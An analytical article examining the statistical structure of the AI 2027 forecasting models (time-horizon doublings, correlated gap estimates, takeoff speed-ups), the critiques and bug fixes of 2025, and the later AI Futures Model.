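Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI can already do all AI research, so it does not estimate when AI will reach that point. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, needed estimates of both the timing and the speed of AI progress, and it came with a separate model for each. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when an AI company will have a superhuman coder (SC). *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.

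A company has a superhuman coder (SC) when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI has to be able to carry out experiments, but it doesn't have to be able to decide which ones are worth running.

### Extending the time horizon trend

The simpler of the two timelines methods extrapolates the trend METR measured in AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. Lifland and Jurkovic use a success rate of 80%, at which the best AI of early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 15 minutes. The method estimates how many times the time horizon has to double before an AI is an SC, and how long the doublings will take.

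| Input (median and 80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon required | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Doubling time in early 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | same |
| Chance that doublings speed up / stay the same / slow down | 45% / 45% / 10% | 40% / 50% / 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | same |
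| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | same |

A year here means 2,000 working hours. Lifland sets such a long requirement because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and because the people METR timed were not the best engineers and were unfamiliar with the code.

If doublings speed up, each one takes 10% less time than the last. If they slow down, each takes 10% more. How much the required horizon matters depends heavily on which of these a run draws. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time needed to reach Lifland's median and the two ends of his interval is:

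| Required horizon | Doublings speed up | Stay the same | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28 months | 42 months | 64 months |
| 10 years | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |
| 1,200 years | 41 months | 104 months | 365 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic don't mention any correlation between the inputs to this method, so they presumably drew them independently. That is questionable for the doubling time and the growth shape. METR found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025 but only three and a half months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic cite this speed-up as a reason to think both that the doubling time is short and that doublings are getting faster. These claims are probably both true if the speed-up is real and probably both false if it is a blip in the data.

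Reaching a required horizon of 10 years takes 29 months if the first doubling takes 3.5 months and growth accelerates, and 114 months if every doubling takes seven months. The two mixed cases, a steady doubling time of 3.5 months and a first doubling of seven months with accelerating growth, both take 57 months. If each input were equally likely to take either value, independent draws would put half the runs at 57 months. If the shorter doubling time always came with accelerating growth and the longer one with steady growth, half the runs would take 29 months and the other half 114.

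Both timelines methods also let AI speed up its own development. The simulation first calculates the wait for an SC at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland and Jurkovic attribute half of that progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. The simulation then multiplies the algorithmic half by a factor for AI assistance, which grows as AI gets closer to being an SC. Lifland's median for the final factor is 8.5, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 40, and Jurkovic's is 5.5. With Lifland's median inputs, this feedback cuts the wait roughly in half. The speed-up depends on the fraction of the distance to an SC already covered, so it shortens long and short waits by the same proportion.

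The model also halves the growth of compute from 2029 and the human contribution to research from about 2028, if there is no SC by then. These slowdowns affect only the cases where SC arrives late, so they stretch the late tail further.

### Adding up the gaps

The second method, benchmarks and gaps, is the one Lifland trusts more. It first estimates when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of METR tasks in AI research engineering that people typically work on for eight hours. Lifland's 80% interval for that date is September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's is August 2025 to November 2026. The method then divides everything that separates such an AI from an SC into seven gaps, which the AI crosses one after another.

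Lifland and Jurkovic define a milestone for each gap. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so no gap can be negative. They then estimate how many months each gap would take at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, made its own estimates.

| Gap | What the AI must newly handle | Lifland (median and 80% interval) | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Tasks that take people about a month | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 | 12.7 |
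| Engineering complexity | Very large codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that interact | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The exact work done at AI companies | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times the workers at 30 times the speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 | 13.5 |
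| Other | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 | 14.7 |

The model calculates the time horizon gap from a doubling time and a required horizon, as in the simpler method. The other six gaps are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Lifland and Jurkovic draw samples "with a positive correlation", because if one of these abilities is hard to build, the others probably will be too.

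A footnote gives a correlation coefficient of 0.7 and the standard method of drawing from a multivariate normal distribution and matching percentiles. The correlation seems to cover only the six lognormal gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic state no correlation for the RE-Bench date, the doubling time, the growth shape or the speed-up from AI, and those inputs were probably independent.

### How correlation brings the date forward

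If the six lognormal gaps were perfectly dependent, every gap would be at the same percentile in each run, so each percentile of the total would be the sum of the gaps' values at that percentile. With Lifland's numbers, the 10th percentile would be 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 4.3 months, the median 24.5 months and the 90th percentile 151 months.

The other rows in this table are approximate calculations from the same six distributions. All figures are in months at the 2024 pace, before any speed-up from AI.

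| Correlation between the gaps | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of a year or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 44 | 130 | 3% |
| 0.7, as in the model | 6 | 30 | 150 | 22% |
| Perfect | 4.3 | 24.5 | 151 | 30% |

The total is short only if all six gaps are short. The chance that every gap falls at or below its 10th percentile is one in a million if they are independent, about 1.4% if their correlation is 0.7, and 10% if they are perfectly dependent. Correlation therefore makes a very early SC much more likely.

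Correlation also lowers the median here, unlike in the example of the two delays that last 1 or 9 years, because the distributions of these gaps have long upper tails. Lifland's feedback gap has a median of six months but a one-in-ten chance of lasting 45 months or more, and one gap that long is enough to delay the SC by years. At least one gap falls in the top tenth of its distribution in 47% of runs with independent draws, but in only 10% with perfect dependence, because all the long gaps then occur in the same runs. The average total is about 68 months whatever the correlation, so some extremely late arrivals balance the extra early ones.

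titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a review by a pseudonymous computational physicist, adds up Lifland's six medians to get 24.5 months, but warns that the median of a sum of lognormals is larger than the sum of their medians. That is right unless the gaps are perfectly dependent. By the calculation above, the true median is about a fifth higher in the model as published, and would be about 80% higher with independent gaps.

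The correlation must have a smaller effect on the full forecast, because the RE-Bench date and the time horizon gap add a lot of uncertainty and don't appear to be correlated with the six gaps. AI's help with research also roughly halves the total. In calendar time, the correlation still probably takes several months off the median and makes an SC by 2027 noticeably more likely.

Nobody appears to have published a run of the model without the gap correlation. Lifland and Jurkovic's appendix has runs without the feedback from AI research, without the built-in acceleration of the time horizon, and without either, but none without the correlation. titotal also removed the feedback, which moved Lifland's median four years later, but kept the correlation. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* (2025), mentions that the firm used the published code to test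 different assumptions, but doesn't list them.

### Is 0.7 a reasonable number?

Lifland and Jurkovic don't explain why they chose 0.7, but their table of estimates provides some indirect support for a positive correlation. FutureSearch's median is higher than Lifland's for all six lognormal gaps, and Jurkovic's is never higher than Lifland's. This consistent order would be unlikely if opinions about the gaps were unrelated. It suggests that forecasters have a general view of how hard it is to get from benchmarks to real work, and that someone who is wrong about one gap will tend to be wrong about the rest in the same direction.

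Schwarz praises the method because forecasters can estimate the parts "independently and sum up". The simulation can still correlate gaps that were estimated separately, but estimating them separately makes it easy to overlook what they have in common.

The milestones build on each other. FutureSearch expects AI to need good planning skills to work without feedback, and thinks AI will probably have learned them while crossing the earlier gaps. If AI crosses those gaps without learning to plan, planning could become the main obstacle to working without feedback. A fast start would then make a slow finish more likely, which is a negative correlation. A single correlation shared by every pair of gaps can't represent both this effect and the general difficulty of the problem.

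The model also seems to treat the time horizon and engineering complexity gaps as independent, although both estimates rest on the time horizon trend. Lifland estimated the engineering complexity gap by assuming that the amount of code AI can handle grows in proportion to its time horizon and that both double about every three months by then. If a run draws a doubling time of nine months, the same reasoning would make the engineering gap three times as long. The model could have included this link by using the doubling time as a shared variable.

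### The April 2025 dates

| Median date of an SC (80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon method | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The overall judgements also allow for things the models leave out, such as wars, regulation and setbacks at the leading companies. All the model-based forecasts have 2027 as one of the most likely years for an SC, but all three overall judgements have later medians. Kokotajlo said in a comment on titotal's review that the scenario is set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median at the time of writing. Lifland's median from the time horizon method was August 2027, and corrections later moved it to November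 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025).

The choice of forecaster changes the median of the benchmarks and gaps model by about five years, probably more than the choice of correlation does. The two choices are related because each forecaster applies one outlook to every gap, so a simulation that mixed all three sets of estimates would make the gaps dependent even without a specified correlation.

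### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The takeoff model assumes that the SC arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and that training compute stops growing. Three more milestones follow. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher at everything, including choosing experiments, and has an SC's advantages in speed and numbers. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap, on a log scale, between the best and median researchers at an AI company. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has a similar lead over the best humans at every cognitive task.

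For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need without help from AI. They then divide that time by the AI speedup, which rises exponentially from one milestone to the next.

| Step to | Time needed by humans alone (80% interval) | Speed-up at start and end | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
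| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1 million) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Nineteen years of human research would take about nine months at a constant speed-up of 25 and less than one month at 250. If the speed-up rises from 25 to 250 during the research, it would take between three and four months. The median date for ASI is April 2028, but the 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

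The speed-ups are point estimates because Jurkovic and Lifland didn't have time to include uncertainty about them, as they explain in *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, the page for the model's code. That uncertainty would affect several steps at once, because Kokotajlo and Lifland get the last two speed-ups by multiplying the one for the superhuman AI researcher, first by about 10 and then by 8. One of their methods gives 26 for the researcher speed-up, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139. If the true value is 8 and the later multiples are right, the last two steps take about a year and a half in total instead of five or six months. If it is 139, they take about a month. Treating the researcher speed-up as a shared variable would therefore have widened the forecast, and by more than drawing the three speed-ups separately would have.

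### One draw for two steps

The model treats the human-only times differently, linking them through the returns to research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that automating the company's median researcher takes the equivalent of ten years of research at the 2025 level of effort. In their central case, humans would need five more years to reach a superhuman AI researcher. Cumulative effort then grows from 10 to 15 years, or 0.58 doublings. A small survey of AI researchers suggested that this improvement would make research about five times as productive, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4.

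This r counts doublings in the value of AI's research labour, whereas Davidson's counts doublings in software efficiency. Kokotajlo and Lifland put Davidson's latest estimate at 1.2. They think their higher number is justified because new algorithms reduce the compute needed for existing abilities and also produce abilities that the old algorithms might not reach with any amount of compute. Davidson doubles r to allow for this, which they consider too little.

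A superintelligent AI researcher requires twice as big an improvement as the one from the median researcher to the best, so with the same r, it needs twice as many doublings of effort. If x is the number of years for the earlier improvement, the human-only time for the new one is:

(10 + x) × ((10 + x)/10)² − (10 + x)

When x is 5 years, this formula gives the 19 years in the table. The model draws x from a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years, and sets a correlation of 0.8 between x and the time from SC to superhuman AI researcher. The step to ASI uses a similar formula, with a separate draw for the size of the improvement. The next table fixes that size at its median, 1.5 times the previous step, and shows how the result changes with x.

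| x (years) | Implied r | Human-only years to superintelligent AI researcher | Further human-only years to ASI | Calendar time for both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2.3 | 4 | about two weeks |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 80 | 5 months |
| 25 | 1.3 | 390 | 18,000 | 36 years |

A single draw thus makes both steps fast or both slow, which accounts for much of the very wide range of ASI dates. If each step had its own independent x, a slow step would often follow a fast one, and both extremes would be less common. Sharing r makes sense because the steps use the same research process, but it makes the model rely heavily on one intuitive guess. An r of 17 is far above 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, and even the slow end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval has r above 1.

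### Why the takeoff time can't be added to a later date

The takeoff model's estimate of 13 months between SC and ASI assumes that the SC arrives in March 2027. Such an early arrival would be evidence about how hard the remaining steps are, so one can't combine the two models just by adding 13 months to a median SC date of, say, 2030.

Kokotajlo and Lifland explicitly use this evidence when they consider whether a superhuman AI researcher might require new scientific ideas. They argue that most barriers that would make such a researcher infeasible in 2027 "would also block SC", so an SC in 2027 makes those barriers less likely. By the same argument, an SC that arrives in 2033 makes them more likely, so takeoff should be slower. Davidson had a similar reason for correlating a high training requirement with a wide effective compute gap.

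Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance of a serious barrier. Without it, the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in 2027 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) one year later. With it, the SC arrives in 2033 and ASI five years later. ASI then arrives in either 2028 or 2038. Adding the one-year takeoff to both SC dates would give 2028 or 2034, so the later date would be four years too early.

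Some links have the opposite direction. If an SC arrives late because coding turned out to be the hardest part of AI research, it may already have all the other skills, and the step to superhuman AI researcher would then take no time. The model gives this case a 15% probability, and it is more plausible if the SC is late for that reason. A later SC would also have more compute for experiments.

The formula itself also assumes that the SC arrives in March 2027, because its figure of ten years of accumulated research is an estimate for that date. If the SC arrived late enough for the figure to be 15 years, and r was still 4, each doubling of effort would require 50% more work. The human-only time to a superintelligent AI researcher would be 28 years instead of 19.

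The two models also treat the factor by which an SC speeds up research differently. It is a distribution in the timelines model, with a median of 8.5 for Lifland, but a constant 5 in the takeoff model. A high value would both bring the SC forward and make the takeoff faster. Two separate simulations can't represent that link because they don't use the same draw for both stages, as a single simulation can. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the pair with one model.

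## Criticism and revision of the AI 2027 timelines model, 2025

Soon after *AI 2027* came out, readers noticed that its timelines model did not link two inputs, the time horizon at the start of a run and the chance that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. Lifland added the link in May 2025 and measured its effect separately from that month's other changes. Few forecasters have published such a test.

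### Why the time horizon becomes infinite

In April, Lifland had put a 45% chance on doublings speeding up, with each one taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the second takes 0.9T, the third 0.81T, and so on. The first n doublings take:

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds T/0.1, or ten times the length of the first doubling. The horizon doubles infinitely many times within that period and so becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this happens 45 months after April 2025, in January 2029, or sooner if AI speeds up research. Lifland's 80% interval for the first doubling, 2.5 to 9 months, puts the date between May 2027 and October 2032.

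The formula for that date contains neither the starting horizon nor the horizon required for a superhuman coder (SC). Those inputs only determine how many doublings a run needs, and the later doublings take almost no time. All the doublings after the first 20 take about five and a half months in total. titotal pointed out that, on this curve, an AI starting with a horizon of one nanosecond would still reach a horizon of a trillion years before the end of 2029.

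### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion. The median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035, and the most likely date was mid-2026. titotal cited the result as evidence that the curve was a strange choice.

The time needed to reach Lifland's median requirement of 10 years, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and no help from AI, shows where the problem lies:

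| Growth of the time horizon | Starting from 15 minutes | Starting from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings speed up | 37 months | 45 months |
| Stay the same | 73 months | 234 months |
| Slow down | 168 months | over 500 years |

When doublings speed up, the absurd starting point delays arrival by only eight months. With Lifland's settings, doublings speed up in 45% of runs, and nearly all of those runs still arrive early. Together with the fastest tenth or so of the other runs, which have short doubling times or a lot of help from AI, they make up about half the total and so determine the median.

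Lifland first replied, correctly, that medians of 2027 and 2035 were very different results. He later agreed that the model was probably wrong to give about a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within a year when starting from AIs that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work.

The problem is much smaller for realistic changes to the starting horizon. titotal also objected that the model treats the 15-minute starting horizon as exact, although METR's measurement has wide error bars. If the true figure were 30 minutes, the wait would be 4.5 months shorter with steady doublings and less than a month shorter with accelerating ones.

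### Making the growth shape depend on the horizon

In an update to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, Lifland wrote that the probability of accelerating doublings "is not independent of the starting time horizon". Someone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower that probability, because the arguments for acceleration are stronger at long horizons. For example, moving from one-month to two-month projects may require far fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks.

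This dependence was easy to miss because the starting horizon is a constant. Every simulated run began at exactly 15 minutes, so no correlation with it could be computed. Even a perfect analysis of the runs would have missed the problem, which appeared only when someone changed the constant.

Lifland replaced the single probability with a schedule. In the time horizon method, doublings speed up from the start in 25% of runs and slow down in 10%. In the rest they begin at a steady pace and speed up once the horizon passes a randomly drawn threshold. One possible threshold is 0.045 months, or about a working day. With the same inputs as before, the threshold affects the wait as follows:

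| Horizon at which doublings begin to speed up | Time from 15 minutes to 10 years |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 months |
| 8 hours | 54 months |
| 1 month | 65 months |
| Never | 73 months |

If these thresholds stay fixed, starting from 15 nanoseconds adds more than 13 years to every row, because the horizon must first grow to 15 minutes at a steady pace. The schedule begins at the current horizon by default. It does not adjust automatically when users choose a lower one, so Lifland tells them to extend the schedule themselves.

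The change moved the median five months later in the time horizon method and one month earlier in the benchmarks and gaps method. Lifland explains that both methods had used the same probability even though they start at different horizons. The time horizon method starts at 15 minutes, where the new probability is lower than the old one. The benchmarks and gaps method starts extrapolating when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench. Lifland puts the horizon at that point between half an hour and 15 hours, where the chance of acceleration is higher.

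The growth shape also matters less in the second method because the AI needs only about five doublings to reach the required horizon. If the first doubling takes three months, the method's median, the five take 15 months at a steady pace and 12 if they speed up. Lifland warns that the measured effects are imprecise by a month or two because each comes from only 5,000 simulations, so the one-month change may not be real.

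### A second link

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, also recommends linking the starting horizon to the length of the first doubling. If doublings get faster as the horizon grows, they must have been slower when it was shorter, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling. In the project's example, the first doubling takes five months from a horizon of 15 minutes. Lowering the starting horizon to one millisecond moves it back about 20 doublings, so the first doubling should take about 40 months. The horizon then becomes infinite after about 33 years instead of about four.

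The two links produce very different results on the nanosecond test. Growing from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes 13 years if each doubling takes the same time until then, but about 160 years if doublings speed up throughout. A forecast that starts at 15 minutes does not require choosing between these results.

The second link does matter when someone updates the model. Suppose 4.5 months pass and the horizon doubles to 30 minutes, as predicted. A user who enters the new date and horizon but leaves the doubling time at 4.5 months will move the predicted date of an infinite horizon 4.5 months later. If the user also shortens the doubling time to 4.05 months, the predicted date doesn't change.

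### The other changes of May 2025

Lifland credits a reader, Peter Johnson, with suggesting or inspiring all of the May changes. The table sorts them by what they altered.

| Change | What it altered | Effect on the median, time horizon method | Effect on the median, benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | Feedback | +13 months | +8 months |
| Chance of accelerating doublings rises with the horizon | Dependence | +5 | −1 |
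| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | Single input | +3 | +2 |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | Single input | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of growth in research labour | Single input | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of growth in compute | Single input | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how much each doubling shortens | Single input | +1 | +1 |
| All changes together | – | +18 | +15 |

The median for the time horizon method moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the median for the benchmarks and gaps method moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The separate effects don't add up exactly to the total shifts, which Lifland attributes to the small number of simulations.

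Most of the shift came from fixing the feedback. In the April version, AI that made software progress five times as fast would keep it five times as fast indefinitely. The May version combines human labour, AI labour and compute into research effort, and assumes that each doubling of total effort brings the same amount of progress, as Davidson's model does. The speedup therefore shrinks over time, because AI's extra effort raises the total and the next doubling takes more work. Suppose researchers have accumulated ten years of effort at the current rate, and AI then multiplies the rate by five. Progress is 4.3 times as fast as it would have been without AI in the first year, 3.3 times in the second and 2.8 times in the third.

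Replacing the fixed 10% shortening rate with a distribution hardly moves the median, although the rate matters a great deal in a single run. titotal called the fixed 10% one of the most influential numbers in the model and thought it "crazy" to give it no uncertainty. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, and after 22.5 months if each is 20% shorter. A distribution centred near 10% includes rates above and below that value, and their effects largely cancel at the median. They probably widen the tails, but Lifland reports only the effect on the median.

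Lifland's notes on the update don't mention any correlation between the newly uncertain inputs. If a short first doubling time tends to come with a high shortening rate, very early dates for an infinite horizon become more common, because the time until that point is the first doubling time divided by the shortening rate.

### The interpolation bug

titotal also found a serious error in the feedback by running the model backwards. The code implied that algorithmic progress in 2022 was only about 0.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which makes no sense if AI assistance can only help. It also contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

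The error was in how the model interpolated between the speed-up from today's AI and that from an SC. With a speed-up of 1.1 today and 8.5 for an SC, Lifland had meant to interpolate the gains above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5. The code interpolated the full multipliers instead. Halfway to an SC, the two calculations give:

- intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87
- coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

In the model, AI assistance sped up only the algorithmic half of progress, so overall progress at the halfway point was about twice as fast as in 2024, when it should have been about 1.4 times as fast. According to the AI Futures Project, which explained the error in December, fixing only this bug would have moved the original time horizon median about nine months later.

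This fix, the May changes and a few small ones together moved the median 27 months later, to November 2029, and lowered the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The two repairs to the feedback account for roughly 22 of those months, and the link between horizon and growth shape accounts for about five. The AI Futures Project likewise attributes most of the further delay in its December 2025 replacement model to better modelling of AI research automation.

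The bug had also hidden an error in the model's median doubling time, which was shorter than the long-run trend implied. Runs with steady doublings should therefore have fitted the early data badly, but they fitted fairly well because the bug made past AI research too slow in the model, which offset the short doubling time. Once the project fixed the bug, the steady runs fitted the early data worse and the accelerating runs fitted better, though the project admits that the good fit was partly luck.

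### Links that the May update left out

titotal found a similar missing link in benchmarks and gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic had lowered the median doubling time to about three months by the time AI masters RE-Bench, partly because doublings might have sped up by then. But the model used the lower figure in every run, including those in which doublings were supposed to stay the same. In such a run, five doublings take 15 months instead of the 22.5 they would take at the original pace. The AI Futures Project agreed that this "was not implemented in an ideal way", but expected a correction to make little difference because the time horizon plays a small part in that method.

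The engineering complexity gap has the opposite problem. Lifland's estimate uses a three-month doubling time, which is the median at the point when AI masters RE-Bench. By titotal's count, the AI then needs eight more doublings before it starts on that gap. If the doublings speed up, the doubling time by then is about 1.3 months, and the gap should be less than half as long. The project replied that this "might be true". It didn't fix the link between the doubling time and the length of the gap because the replacement model no longer estimates the gaps one by one.

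titotal mostly studied the model with each input at its median, and gave the warning about sums of lognormals as a caveat to this shortcut. The project checked the time horizon method and found that the shortcut barely changed the date. The main calculation there is a product, the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. The required horizon is lognormal, so the number of doublings, which depends on its logarithm, follows a bell curve. With Lifland's inputs drawn independently, the median of the product is about 4% below the product of the medians. titotal's warning matters more for benchmarks and gaps, which adds up lognormals.

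A graph published with *AI 2027* caused further confusion. Its curve left out AI's help with research. Each doubling was meant to be 15% shorter than the last instead of 10%, which the project describes as a crude way to account for that help. titotal objected that no run of the model had produced the curve. The project apologised, and later found that a bug had also given the curve the wrong shape.

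### Is accelerating growth plausible?

The main remaining disagreement is about how likely doublings are to speed up without help from AI. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. titotal concluded that the data can't support such complicated models, and that forecasters would also have to know how all the parameters interact. The AI Futures Project replied that if forecasters leave out an important factor, they just have to adjust for it by intuition afterwards.

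The project now thinks it should have given accelerating growth a probability above 45%. Its main argument is that METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. titotal doesn't accept infinite horizons, because a person with almost unlimited time could achieve things far beyond any ordinary project.

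Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Lifland's intuition is that it becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. Lifland's estimates of how hard different doublings would be imply that each doubling takes about 7% less progress than the last between hours and weeks, but 30% less between weeks and years. By these estimates, a fixed 10% reduction is too high at short horizons and too low at long ones. This supports making the growth shape depend on the horizon, but the evidence is one forecaster's intuition.

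Johnson also objected that the model may count the same evidence twice. Lifland and Jurkovic had cited the faster doublings since 2024 as a reason to expect acceleration, but the model also assumes that AI was already speeding up research. If AI's help caused the faster doublings, they aren't evidence of a separate tendency to accelerate, so a forecaster who believes AI has a large effect should give less weight to that tendency. Lifland replied that these are separate mechanisms, which is true but doesn't make the evidence for them independent.

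By December the project no longer relied much on the recent data. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* argued against putting more than a small weight, such as 5%, on an accelerating fit to METR's measurements. The project mostly agreed about the data and replied that the case for acceleration was mainly conceptual. This weakens the double-counting objection, but it also means the probability rests almost entirely on judgement.

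Newer measurements haven't settled whether horizon growth is accelerating. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that the length of tasks AI completes half the time doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025, then made a large but unreliably measured jump in early 2026. The 2025 pace is faster than the AI 2027 model's median doubling time of 4.5 months, but a new steady pace would explain it as well as continuing acceleration would. METR left accelerating horizon growth out of its 2026 model and describes this as a conservative assumption.

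## The AI Futures Model, December 2025

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the two *AI 2027* models, covers the period from the present day to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in a single simulation. Each run uses the same sampled parameter values throughout. In a run with a low β, which means that research ideas run out slowly, AI automates coding sooner and improves faster afterwards. Timelines and takeoff are therefore linked even if no correlation is specified.

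The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. An AC can be slower and more expensive than a superhuman coder (SC), so it arrives earlier. Takeoff here means the time from the AC to ASI.

### How a run works

As in Davidson's model, effective compute determines what AI can do. The simulated company splits its chips in fixed proportions between training AI, running experiments and running AI coders.

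The model uses time horizons only to set the effective compute that an AC requires. It extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons against effective compute to the horizon the forecaster thinks an AC needs. A separate S-shaped curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. This curve reaches 100% at the AC requirement. Its other adjustable parameter is set to match an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today, as one of the modellers explains in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

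Automating most coding tasks speeds up research much less than one might expect, for three reasons. The tasks that AI can't do yet hold up the rest. Many coders working in parallel get in each other's way, so the model uses roughly the square root of total coding labour. Coders also need chips to run their experiments. The next table uses the default settings that Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, lists in the same comment thread. The figures are only illustrative because they assume unlimited AI labour on automated tasks, fixed compute, and equal weights for labour and compute.

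| Coding tasks automated | Total coding labour | After losses from parallel work | Pace of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 32 times | 5.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 1,000 times | 32 times | 4.5 times |

With unlimited labour on every task, the pace would be 87 times today's, though the forecasters' 90% interval for this limit runs from 2 to 201.

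The model then multiplies the pace of experiments by research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. At first AI replaces only the researchers with the worst taste, which hardly changes the average taste, but once AI surpasses most researchers, the average rises with AI's taste.

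The model multiplies taste by the pace of experiments to get research effort, R. Software efficiency, S, then grows by the same law as in METR's model, S′ = R × S^(1−β). Higher efficiency raises effective compute, which automates more coding and improves AI's taste. This loop works the same way before and after the AC.

### Which inputs move together

Several inputs are shared variables because they affect both stages, including β and the limit on what unlimited coding labour can achieve. If that limit is 2, automated coding can at most double the pace of research, so AI helps little before or after the AC. If it is 201, AI could speed up both stages a great deal.

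The forecasters also correlated the parameters that control how quickly AI improves at coding with those that control how quickly its research taste improves. AI Futures Project describes these correlations in the post announcing the model, but doesn't give coefficients there. The correlations seem reasonable, since an AI that learns one skill quickly from a given amount of training will probably learn the other quickly too.

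The three time horizon inputs are the current doubling time, the horizon an AC needs, and the factor by which each doubling gets easier or harder than the last. They affect the rest of the run almost entirely through the effective compute that an AC requires. METR considers the model far too sensitive to the doubling factor, which can move the AC's arrival from 2028 to 2049. Lifland's distribution for this factor is wide. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, he puts about 90% on doublings getting easier, up from 45% for *AI 2027*.

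As in the *AI 2027* model, the required horizon matters much less if doublings speed up. Suppose the horizon starts at 30 minutes, the first doubling takes 5.5 months, the inputs to AI progress keep growing at a steady rate, and AI doesn't help with research. Raising the required horizon from 3 years to 125 years (roughly Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians) then adds about six months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and two and a half years if every doubling takes the same time.

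Kokotajlo suspects that the pattern of time horizon doublings and the horizon an AC needs shouldn't be independent inputs. Switching his own forecast to steady doublings, with everything else unchanged, delays the AC by five years, to 2034. But he doubts that everything else should stay unchanged. Steady doublings would never produce the infinite horizon he expects AI to reach, so to believe in them he would have to change what he means by a time horizon, and therefore the horizon he thinks an AC needs.

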